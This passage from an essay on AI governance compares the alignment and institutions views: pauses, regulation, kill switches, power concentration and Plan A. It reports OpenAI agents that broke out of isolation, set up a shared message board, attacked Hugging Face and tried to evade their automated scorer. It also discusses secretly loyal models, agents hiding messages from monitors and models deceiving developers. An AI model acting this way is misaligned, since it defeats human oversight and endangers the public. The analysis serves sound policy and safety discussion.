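Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment, objected to the 2025 essay in its comments. He first denied that people in his field think alignment is sufficient, asked Casper to name some who did, and mentioned that MIRI had left technical research for governance. Casper replied that he was judging by actions, and that most people who work in fields like interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) act as though alignment were enough. Byrnes rightly called this circular, since people with technical jobs will naturally spend their days on technical work.

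Byrnes's more important objection is that alignment is necessary. Without it, he wrote, humanity will end up with "a recipe for summoning more and more powerful demons". Using the recipe will be very profitable, and more and more people will get hold of it. He sees only two ways to avoid extinction: either humanity never builds superintelligence, or researchers invent adequate safety practices and everyone who matters follows them. The second way requires the research to succeed first, because inspectors can't make companies follow a safe method that nobody has invented. Byrnes thinks both ways are very hard.

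He compared this to biosafety level 4, the strictest standard for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Byrnes complained that a research institute in Wuhan was still studying potential pandemic viruses under the much weaker level 2, but he didn't think this made inventing level 4 a waste of time. He thought one group should make the strict precautions cheap and convenient, another should press laboratories to use them, and a third should argue against doing the riskiest research at all.

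Casper agreed that level 4 laboratories are good to have and said he wasn't against alignment solutions, but he objected that the leading companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies. He also rejected Byrnes's claim that further progress on alignment is necessary, writing "it's more likely than not that we're already sufficiently good at it". Byrnes answered that this was a separate claim and deserved its own essay. He would have agreed with an essay about how badly prepared the world's institutions were, but disagreed with one saying that alignment was easy.

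Casper and Byrnes mostly disagree about a technical forecast. Casper expects today's methods, or something close to them, to be good enough, while Byrnes expects future AI to differ from today's in ways that make alignment much harder. The nuclear example shows that a reliable technology can still endanger everyone, but it can't settle this disagreement, because nuclear deterrence would be useless if warheads launched themselves.

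The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence for each of them. OpenAI's agents did something nobody had asked for, so alignment was not yet good enough. But according to Perez, OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, which fits Casper's expectation that disasters will happen where people haven't taken every precaution. Byrnes's position seems stronger, because it allows for both kinds of failure.

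### Whether smarter minds would make institutions obsolete

Another commenter thought the idea of a never-ending challenge made little sense. The commenter argued that controlling or aligning very powerful AI would change everything about global coordination, since most coordination problems can be solved by being smarter, and that if people failed to do this, they would have no say in the matter. Either way, the commenter expected a decisive period of a few decades at most. Humanity would then hand over to a more capable successor, perhaps AI or enhanced humans, and whether that successor shared human preferences would be largely a technical question.

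Casper suspected that the disagreement was about whether normal human institutions would lose control and a small regime would take over the world. He thought this unlikely, and worried that people could use the idea to justify harmful actions. The commenter replied that no small regime was involved, and Casper acknowledged the misunderstanding. The commenter added that the internet and democracy had already forced governments to change how they work, and that much greater intelligence would force them to change again. The commenter thought it didn't matter whether today's institutions survived, as long as their successors made good decisions.

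Greater intelligence would surely help where two sides have missed a deal that would benefit both. It would help less when two leaders with brilliant advisers each want to rule the same territory. It could also make cheating easier both to hide and to detect. Even if the commenter is right, institutions much like today's would have to keep the world safe during those few decades. Someone who expects a handover within 30 years should still want most of what Casper asks for, but would have more reason to fund alignment research and less reason to worry about whether an agency can last for centuries.

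### AI as normal technology

Casper assumes that AI may be catastrophic, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that keeping AI under control requires drastic measures or a technical breakthrough. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but stayed under human control.

Their first reason is that people and organisations adopt technology slowly. It took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station for electricity to show up clearly in productivity figures, partly because owners had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Organisations are even slower to adopt technology where mistakes are dangerous. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in testing but missed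 two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on doctors having already suspected an infection.

The second reason is that they think people can control AI without fully aligning it. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training it to refuse bad requests will never work very well. Better protection comes from email filters, audits, limits on what a system may access, and circuit breakers that halt it automatically. The same defences would help against an AI with the wrong goals. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They expect that an AI which took its orders absurdly literally would fail in some minor job long before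 anyone gave it an important one.

Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to work on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that restricting access relies on a single chokepoint. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, and one discovery that made training cheaper could defeat the policy. They would rather governments find and fix software flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA, because these measures help no matter who attacks.

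They acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that resilience needs legislation, money and many agencies that work well together, and the American federal government isn't known for being good at this. Giving an order to one company is far easier. Their alternative to drastic intervention therefore also depends on capable institutions, many of which don't exist yet.

### How the assumptions look in late 2026

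The forecast of slow adoption has held up fairly well across the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a critic, the journalist Derek Thompson, who grants that growth has been average and American unemployment is under 5%. But attackers, as they also concede, don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption protects computer networks much less than it protects jobs.

*AI as Normal Technology* also assumed that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, and much less from developing it. The events of July 2026 are strong evidence against this, because they involved agents that no customer had adopted. Perez reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, set up their own message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An AI may fail early on, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected,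 but the failure may still do harm.

On the other hand, the defence that worked was the kind they recommend. Hugging Face's own security team and software agents detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was behind it. This is encouraging, but it is a single success against agents that seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI would score them. It provides little evidence about whether similar defences would stop an AI that was trying to take over.

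Their case for control also depends on AI never becoming much more capable than people who have AI to help them. They tested this assumption with two predictions, that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events like elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction clearly failed, it would be hard to keep believing that ordinary safeguards were enough.

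The authors have since qualified their view. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation that will try to measure progress towards self-improving AI. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also say existing institutions need serious reform, alignment is one defence among several, and slowing down can buy valuable time.

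Their main evidence against an imminent discontinuity is that AI does much worse on open-ended work than on tasks whose answers are easy to check. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. Companies have released stronger models since then, and the group plans to repeat the test regularly.

The AI Futures Project disputes nearly all of this. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects six of the original essay's theses, including slow adoption and the idea that control without alignment is sufficient. The words "unless and until" have narrowed the dispute, since both sides agree that self-improving AI could change everything and differ over how likely it is and how much warning there would be. But people who expect self-improving AI most need guidance for that case, where the normal-technology framework helps least.

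### Rules between AI agents

Institutions could also govern the AIs themselves. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that developers can't guarantee safety by aligning one model at a time, for three reasons.

The model may have learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still skilfully avoided every obstacle, but they ran past the coin to the end of the level. A model may also ignore its safety instructions when they get in the way of a goal. Agents that behave well alone may still cause harm when they interact. For example, two pricing programs that are each instructed to earn as much as possible can learn to keep prices high, even though nobody told them to collude and both are following their instructions.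 Testing each program separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

The proposed remedy is a "governance graph", a formal description of who may act, what others can observe, what an agent loses by taking each action, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Monitors watch the agents at work and reward or penalise them. The aim is to make good behaviour an agent's best choice, whatever its hidden goals. A companion paper on pricing agents calls this deterrence.

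An invented example shows how deterrence works. Suppose an agent gains 10 points by colluding, but if the monitors catch it, it loses those points plus a penalty. If they catch 40% of cases, any penalty above 15 points makes colluding agents lose points on average. If they catch only 10%, the penalty has to be above 90.

Like human law, the approach therefore deters only those who might be caught and would mind the punishment. Pierucci and colleagues note that agents can hide messages in innocent-looking text and that capable models can deceive weaker ones. In July, OpenAI's agents got round the rule that isolated them and then tried to evade the automated scorer monitoring them. An AI strong enough to seize the whole system would have no reason to fear a fine. Pierucci and colleagues present the method as an addition to training a model well, which seems right. It looks most useful for large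 groups of moderately capable agents, where collusion is likely and no single agent can overpower its supervisors.

### Noticing a danger and being able to stop it

Most AI laws give governments ways to learn about dangerous AI but few ways to stop it. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies from around the world and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. These are some of the abilities that the main American and European laws provide:

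| Ability | Examples |
|---|---|
| Make companies publish how they manage serious risks | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
| Make companies report serious incidents | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act |
| Require independent audits every year | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 |
| Make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | The EU AI Act |
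| Halt a model that is running inside a company | None of these laws |

According to the news site The Paypers, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. Both states' definitions include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The state would learn from such a report that a dangerous model was resisting control, but neither law would let it order anyone to turn the model off.

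Illinois goes further on inspection. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not report. But a yearly audit is slow compared with the pace of the technology, and an audit alone doesn't stop a developer from going ahead.

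The European Union has more power. The European Commission can make a company withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it refuses. The power to order a withdrawal or recall covers only whether a model is on the market, so it apparently would not have covered the OpenAI agents in July, which the company had never released. The EU AI Act also requires a "stop" button on high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, but only their operators may press it.

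Laws can give governments broader powers. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets government agencies order a company to suspend a system when a serious incident makes this necessary. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced in July and has not become law, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to cut off access to a model or shut it down after certain kinds of incident.

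Legal authority is also useless if nobody can carry out the order. An AI agent's program may run on one company's servers while the model behind it runs on another's. If the program is shut down, someone can restart it elsewhere, and if only the model is stopped, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI did harm, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the obstacle was mostly a lack of legal authority for economic and informational harms, but mostly a lack of technical ability for physical harms and AI agents. This supports Byrnes, because even an institution with full legal authority would need engineers to invent a working off switch.

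Disclosure and audits are still worth having, because a regulator who can order a shutdown but never sees what happens inside the companies has to guess when to use that power, as the American government showed in June.

### How the United States withdrew two models

The Commerce Department's letter of June 12 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This led Anthropic to withdraw both models for everyone. Fable, the public version, was the same model as Mythos, but with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

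The letter didn't explain the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had given only verbal evidence of a way around the filters, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that if the government applied the same standard to every company, hardly anyone could release a new model. But a senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities was to blame and had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

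Anthropic then trained a new filter to block the method. The government let the models return in stages, and Fable was available worldwide again on July 1, which was 19 days after the order.

Officials took one of the world's most capable models away from its users within hours, without needing a new law. The company obeyed at once, although it thought the order was wrong. This case counts against the claim that governments are too slow to control AI.

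But export controls were a poor tool. An American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign criminal can, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't check their nationality. The order also didn't stop Anthropic from training its next model. Because the government never published its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it prevented a serious attack or, as Anthropic suggested, misunderstood what it had seen.

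*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. This is an example of Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to chokepoints. It doesn't quite show that the order failed, because a short restriction can still get a company to fix something. The government lifted this one after 19 days, and only once Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards.

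The legal basis was shaky too. A week earlier, the president had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing framework and said explicitly that it created no licensing requirement. A legal analysis on the website Just Security argued that courts would immediately block compulsory approval of new models unless a statute supported it. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, called the use of export controls against Anthropic "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Nobody tested the directive in court while it was in force, so it remains unclear whether the government could do the same to a company that refused to comply.

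The improvised process handled restarting better than most of the laws do. Perez notes that the models came back step by step, based on evidence, whereas laws about stopping AI rarely cover how to restart it. A permanent institution would need rules for both stopping and restarting. It would also need to publish what triggers an order, who reviews the evidence, and how a company can appeal.

The government has since moved towards a more regular process, though it is no more open. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had in effect become compulsory approval. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), officials reportedly finished the framework in early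 August but declined to publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Companies therefore can't find out before a release what would get a model withdrawn, and the public can't tell whether the government is checking for the right dangers.

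## Spreading power, and how this conflicts with enforcing a pause

A government that can withdraw an AI model without explaining why could use that power to prevent a disaster or to take a tool away from its opponents. Some supporters of the institutions view therefore want to spread power over AI so widely that nobody can dominate everyone else. Alignment doesn't remove the need for this, because whoever controls a perfectly obedient AI could use it to dominate others.

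Power is already very unequal, but nobody is close to having all of it. As Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration*, almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, yet no company earns even 1% of the world's income. AI could make the imbalance far worse, either because a small group seizes power or because nearly everyone gradually loses it without anybody seizing it.

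### Soldiers and officials who never refuse

Would-be dictators have always needed other people's help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. In the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle, because a leader whose AIs did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would need hardly anyone's cooperation. They worry about three ways this could happen:

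- The head of a government or company replaces staff with AIs that are openly loyal to that person instead of to the law.
- Somebody secretly trains a loyalty into a model, and armies and government agencies then come to depend on it.
- A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack into computers or design weapons.

Better alignment would do little to stop any of this, and a model with a secret loyalty is perfectly aligned with whoever gave it that loyalty. Clear rules about whom military AI must obey would help against open loyalties, and audits might find secret ones. Giving several independent groups access to the best models would prevent any one group from monopolizing them.

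Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, worries about elected governments as well. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he imagines a government ordering AI tax officials to go after its political opponents. Unlike human officials, the AIs would not leak the order, report it or resign. Legislatures and courts have also been slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they may not keep up with what it does.

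Developers could train AIs to refuse such orders, but Barak thinks relying on an AI's good character is "doomed to fail". An AI in a classified system sees very little of the outside world. Unlike a human employee, it can't talk to neighbours or read the news after work, so it may not realise it is helping someone seize power. Barak also doesn't want AIs to decide when to leak state secrets, although he believes Edward Snowden's leaks were good for American civil liberties.

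He would rather give capable AI to the courts, legislators, journalists and citizens who are supposed to keep watch on the government. An AI monitor could read every document, report only what the law required, and then have its memory erased. This seems a better main safeguard than a model's conscience. But letting a model refuse orders gives it much less power than letting it leak secrets, and a refusal stopped the 1991 coup, so it seems reasonable to want both AI monitors and models that can refuse.

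### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control even if nobody planned it and every AI did what its owner asked. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. The argument is that AI could remove this need step by step:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and faster. As people earn less, companies also have less reason to make what ordinary people want.
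2. Governments get most of their revenue from AI companies instead of from wages. They then have less reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and content, as in some countries that live off oil. Strikes lose their force, and AI police don't side with protesters.
3. AI produces most of the news, entertainment and even companionship. Ideas can then spread because they suit AI-run organisations, whether or not they are good for the people who adopt them.
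4. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that hardly need people can lobby for laws that suit them, and citizens who might object have less money, less bargaining power and worse information.

Competition is supposed to keep companies handing decisions to AIs even when people can see the danger. Suppose one company tells its AIs to make it as powerful as possible, and its rival does the same but insists that human managers stay in charge. If the rival's managers take a week over decisions that AIs could make in seconds, the first company wins, and its own managers no longer really run it.

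The most common reply is that aligned AI would let people correct the problem. Shareholders, directors and politicians could ask their AI advisers whether a proposed change would cost them control, and they would have selfish reasons to listen to the answer. A person can still own a company and spend its profits while an AI runs it. If some organisations started to escape human control, voters could change the law and courts could enforce it.

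Supporters of the argument answer that this exaggerates how much control people have now. A prime minister or chief executive already spends much of their time doing what the institution needs, and one who stopped to consult and deliberate might soon lose the job. The advice might not help much, either. An AI under close government supervision could correctly tell a citizen that the system of government needed drastic reform, then refuse to help because the law forbade it.

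The reply is convincing for people who own valuable shares or hold office, since they would have to make an enormous mistake to give everything away. It is much weaker for somebody with no property whose work nobody needs. That person has a vote only as long as the people in charge respect elections. So even if humans as a whole keep control, a few of them could end up with nearly all of it, which is close to the result of a coup. The reply also depends on advisers being honest and wise, so alignment would certainly help with this danger but may not be enough.

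### Buterin's defences and his pause button

Vitalik Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without requiring them to trust whoever is in charge. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) is named after his programme, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The programme aims to speed up technology in general, but especially technology that helps people defend themselves and doesn't give more power to a central authority.

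He thinks defence and decentralisation depend on each other. Small countries and independent communities can survive when defence is easy. If attacking is easy, people either fight until the strongest wins or accept a protector who never gives up power. Spreading technology without regard to defence would therefore not be a solution, because it could help attackers at least as much as defenders.

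Buterin illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the new virus in the air, and instructions for making a vaccine are free to everyone. Only about 60% of people follow basic advice to put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Because air filters have already prevented much of the spread, that is enough to stop the disease without anyone ordering a lockdown. For computers, the equivalent would be software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws.

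Whether defenders can win probably depends on the kind of attack. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because it makes fixing bugs cheap and could give even a small hospital a round-the-clock security team. He is less sure about biological weapons, and sees a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions as a way to "buy time" for physical defences.

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that better filters and safer software would be fine if powerful AI were 50 years away, but superintelligence might come in six. His first answer was legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacked and used to cause a catastrophe. This would give nearly everyone a reason to improve their security. If that wasn't enough, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical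 moment.

One way to do this would be to build a small trusted chip into all industrial AI hardware. The hardware would stop unless it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could shut down a rival's data centres while keeping those of their own army running. Consumer devices would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of a weekly connection to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

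This proposal combines the two views that are usually treated as opposed. Buterin calls both liability and the pause button "temporary stopgaps", because whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. The pause would buy time mainly to build defences that could last.

It would also create a new kind of power, because any one of the three bodies could halt nearly all the world's industrial AI by withholding its signature. That would be a frightening threat once hospitals and banks depended on AI. Still, this power is safer than one that would let its holder stop everyone else's AI while keeping its own running.

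Buterin is unsure whether superintelligence is close. He suggests, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that people who disagree about this could agree in advance on what would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally bad pandemic. Sceptics could accept the deal because they don't expect those things to happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would keep it, since people have already crossed many supposed red lines.

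### Why enforcing a pause concentrates power

Most plans for a pause need inspectors with access to data centres, limits on research, and someone to decide which projects may continue.

Regulation can leave power over a technology spread out. Carlsmith points out that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and that several manufacturers still compete. A national AI regulator could work the same way. Countries have no neutral regulator to rely on, so they might merge their AI projects into one, or one country might use overwhelming AI-based military strength to make the others stop theirs. Whoever controlled the merged project or the dominant military would then have extraordinary power.

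Finding secret research would take even more intrusive methods than finding chips. Carlsmith thinks a system able to rule out all secret research on algorithms would be "extremely scary in itself". He also worries that democracies could give up their lead to authoritarian countries, which might use it to dominate the world permanently.

A pause could also spread power. It would give countries time to build checks and balances for AI, and governments that don't fear misaligned AI might still join to prevent a rival from gaining military supremacy. To make abuse less likely, Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing what they do, and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date would keep inspectors from becoming permanent rulers, but it could also end the pause before alignment research is finished.

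Barak thinks nearly all of AI policy involves a choice between control and distribution, since measures against one disaster can make another more likely. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies may keep them from terrorists, but it also makes it easier for the people who have them to take over. A pause might entrench today's leading companies, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the existing nuclear powers. Barak still wants more research on verification and thinks a verified pause should remain an option.

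Barak also argues that a company able to trust a model with national security, or with training its successor, should be able to make it safe enough for the public. This is only partly convincing, because a billion users will try far more ways round the safeguards than a few thousand employees. But he is right that failures inside a closed organisation are easier to miss, and a spy may be more afraid of a model that reports him than of one that only refuses to help.

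Spreading power also makes a pause harder to enforce. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer able to build a dangerous system has a 2% chance per year of doing so in secret. With five such developers, the chance that at least one does is about 10% a year. With 50, it is about 64%. Close competition is a separate problem. In Gan's game, countries with equally good AI found an agreement harder to keep.

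How serious the conflict is depends on what people want to spread:

| What spreads | How it protects people | Effect on enforcing a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI through a company's servers | Citizens, courts and journalists have capable AI too | Small, because inspectors still know where the chips are |
| Training methods | Outsiders can look for secret loyalties and dangerous research | Mixed, because hidden projects can copy the methods |
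| Model files that anyone can download | No company or government can cut people off | Large, because nobody can recall the files |
| Chips | More countries can build and run their own AI | Large, because inspectors have more sites and developers to watch |
| Income from AI | People without jobs keep some independence | Very little |

People can therefore support a strict pause without much contradiction if they mainly want ordinary people to have good AI advisers and a share of the profits, but not if they want everyone to be able to build and run powerful AI without permission.

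### How Plan A tries to do both

Plan A would spread nearly everything in the table except the model files. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the leading companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Companies in other countries could catch up while the shared ceiling held back the strongest developers.

The main reason for so much openness is to help governments and companies make better decisions. The second, according to *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, is that it would make their power much harder to abuse. For example, *Total research transparency would be nice* points out that openness would make it much harder for a company to plant a secret loyalty in an AI that governments and armies might depend on. Barak, who doesn't agree with everything in Plan A, praised it for spreading information and access instead of restricting them.

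Buterin also thought the plan's threat to destroy data centres if the deal collapsed was an improvement. A handful of powers could each start a worldwide "compute winter", but none could easily cut off its enemies while exempting itself.

The plan's openness has limits, since it would ban downloadable models. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that this made it misleading to present the plan as close to compulsory open source. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) answers that training code reveals more than a finished model, which is a huge collection of numbers that nobody can properly read. Publishing the model would also be more dangerous than publishing the code, because removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than training a new one.

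A commenter with experience of such methods would rather have the model than the training code, because more of today's techniques for examining AI work on models. A team member then conceded that most of the training data would be in a closed database that only AIs could audit fully. The public would have to trust those AIs, which weakens the case that anyone could check for themselves. In another discussion, though, someone from the AI Futures Project said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on downloadable models.

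### Whether Plan A gives governments too much power

Krier's more serious objection is that Plan A takes power from companies and hands it to governments, which have been responsible for most of history's worst atrocities. Officials would have taps on data-centre networks and could shut down 90% of training compute. He argues that the inspections are designed to catch a country breaking the deal, and would do little about a government abusing its own powers. The writer Ramez Naam accepts that the plan has anti-authoritarian aims, but calls it "a recipe for authoritarianism".

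The team replies to Krier that the American government already has these powers. It can find out what happens in data centres, take over a company's production under emergency laws, or block a model with export controls, as it did in June. Under Plan A, the public and foreign governments could at least see what the American government was doing. Everyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban on a training method, and companies would remain private. The rules also wouldn't affect ordinary computers, because they mainly cover chips that cost around $40,000 each, as Astral Codex Ten explains.

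The reply is right that doing nothing would also leave governments with much power, but power that officials improvise, and might lose in court, is weaker than power with permanent staff and equipment already in place. One of the plan's supporters admitted in the discussion that it would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a disadvantage for anyone who expects them to behave badly.

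Transparency also only helps if people can act on what they see. Americans who discovered an abuse could sue or vote the government out, but Chinese citizens could do neither very effectively. Krier asked whether the team understood how the Chinese state works, and the plan does seem optimistic in promising that the public in both countries could watch the regulators. When another critic warned that the two governments might turn Plan A into something more authoritarian, a member of the AI Futures Project answered that the same was true of every other plan. That is partly fair, but some other plans would not build the monitoring system first.

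Krier would prefer that societies muddle through by trial and error, with strict precautions only for a few risks such as biological weapons. He also complains that Plan A imagines a superintelligence that can cure cancer, yet relies on top-down controls to solve the problems of government. The team says that ten extra years would allow much more trial and error, whereas a race might leave only a few months to correct mistakes. Both could be right, because they expect different things from AI. Buterin thinks Plan A's opponents make good sense if AI is a normal technology, but no sense if superintelligence is possible by 2030.

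Davidson warns that if the deal failed, the race would be faster and have more entrants. This objection is harder to dismiss as a disagreement about how powerful AI will become. The plan's answer is the threat to destroy the data centres, so its way of spreading power safely depends on governments being ready to use force.

The plan also does little to keep people economically necessary. Few Americans in its scenario still have jobs, and most presumably rely on the government's dividend. This closely resembles the early steps of gradual disempowerment. Plan A counts on elections and honest AI advisers to prevent the later steps, so it works only if the reply to Kulveit and colleagues is correct.

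### Giving AI the final say

Around 2040, Plan A would take the most dangerous powers away from governments and give them to aligned AIs. This would address the worry about human dictators, but many critics don't want an AI in that position either. In *All Watched Over* (2026), Barak rejects even a benevolent AI dictator, writing that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence". He fears that people may not be able to reach a decentralised future by centralised means.

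The AI Futures Project says its scenario contains many AIs with different goals and values, so no single AI rules. But an AI that guards nuclear missiles against a coup has to judge what counts as a coup. If two people claimed to be president after a disputed election, it would have to choose between them or refuse them both. Courts sometimes face similar questions, but people can replace judges and amend constitutions, whereas they might never be able to take this authority back from the AIs.

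The AIs would also need good judgement about moral and political questions that no test can settle. On the Alignment Forum, a member of the AI Futures Project agreed that this might be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished the team had thought and written about it more carefully. The hope is that many people would work on the problem during the years when they had access to roughly human-level AIs. They would have far more time than in a race, but nobody knows whether it would be enough.

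Ngo and several others would prefer a slower handover, which would give people longer to find out whether the AIs deserve their trust. It would not be easy to arrange. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that people will find it increasingly uncompetitive to keep making decisions themselves, and that they can't control AIs beyond a certain level of capability. It recommends that any handover be to AIs only slightly more capable than is needed to take over safety research and strategy.

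Humans could delay the handover longer only by keeping AI near that level, which would mean keeping the inspectors and the limits on research. Someone who fears governments more than AI might therefore want the handover sooner, while someone who fears both would need a way to keep the inspectors honest for decades.

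## What each view means for regulation, compute controls and research funding

Governments are already writing AI laws and donors are already spending money, though nobody knows how hard alignment is or how far to trust officials with inspectors and off switches. The two views give them different priorities:

| | Delay view | Institutions view |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulation** | Limits on developing stronger AI, which end once an exit condition is met | Lasting rules on how companies and governments build and use AI |
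| **Compute controls** | A limit on large training runs, usually with chips left over for safety research | A permanent register and inspections, or defences that still work when dangerous AI needs few chips |
| **Research funding** | Mostly alignment, and ways to judge whether it has worked | Mostly verification, audits, defences against misuse, and checks on people in power |
| **Open-weight models** | No release near the dangerous level, because a pause can't recall files that people have downloaded | Disputed, because downloadable models spread both power and the means of attack |
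| **International agreements** | The few countries that could catch up, for as long as the research takes | Nearly every country, with a say for each and no end date |

### Where the priorities conflict

Supporters of the delay view judge a law mainly by how much it slows the development of stronger AI. Rules that cover only the sale and use of finished systems may do little to slow it. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* argues that almost any regulation slows AI somewhat, but that rules about deployment may slow it less. It adds that a coalition of people who object to AI products might not object to companies developing stronger ones. On the institutions view, rules about use are at least half the job, because a perfectly aligned system can still help a fraudster or a dictator.

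The views are furthest apart on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The delay view fairly clearly opposes releasing them, at least when they are near the dangerous level. Supporters of the institutions view disagree among themselves. Vitalik Buterin sympathizes with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, and can't take seriously the charge that they are "distillation attackers" who train their models on the answers of leading American ones. He thinks people who expect AI to be about as important as the industrial revolution will naturally want all of humanity to share it, instead of letting a small group in one country decide who gets first-class access. But someone who expects AI to be able to destroy the world within three years will naturally be horrified that anyone is building it. Both reactions make sense, so disputes about open weights are often disputes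 about how powerful the next few models will be.

People divide less neatly over research funding than the table suggests. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* is about the problems that would remain after researchers solved alignment. It warns people working on them not to assume that direct research is the answer. One alternative it considers is pausing frontier development until people know how to solve these problems. A funder could therefore agree with the institutions view about the danger and still spend most of their money on efforts to delay AI development.

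### Measures that serve both

A temporary pause and a permanent regime both need chip registers, outside evaluators, incident reports, whistleblower protection and research on verification to work. Safety cases also serve both. Carlsmith wants AI companies to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, with a neutral third party deciding whether the companies may proceed. Supporters of delay can treat this approval as the condition for ending the delay, while supporters of permanent institutions can treat it as an ordinary licence.

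Carlsmith also thinks the case for stopping now is weaker than the case for "building the brakes" so that governments could stop later if the evidence got worse. People who disagree about whether to stop can still agree on building this capacity, although it would also give governments a new power they could abuse.

In a discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, one commenter argued that a pause would be useful only if governments used it to set up institutions that reduced the risk after it ended. That condition is too strict if a year of alignment research is valuable by itself. But it is a good test for a pause too short for researchers to finish their work, because inspectors and laws might outlast the pause.

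### The 2022 proposal to buy time

In 2022 Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez proposed moving people from alignment research to buying time. They thought that roughly 20% of alignment researchers were then working on buying time, and recommended 40% to 60%. They assumed that AI as capable as people would probably arrive in 5 to 15 years and that existing approaches to alignment were unlikely to work.

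They gave four main reasons:

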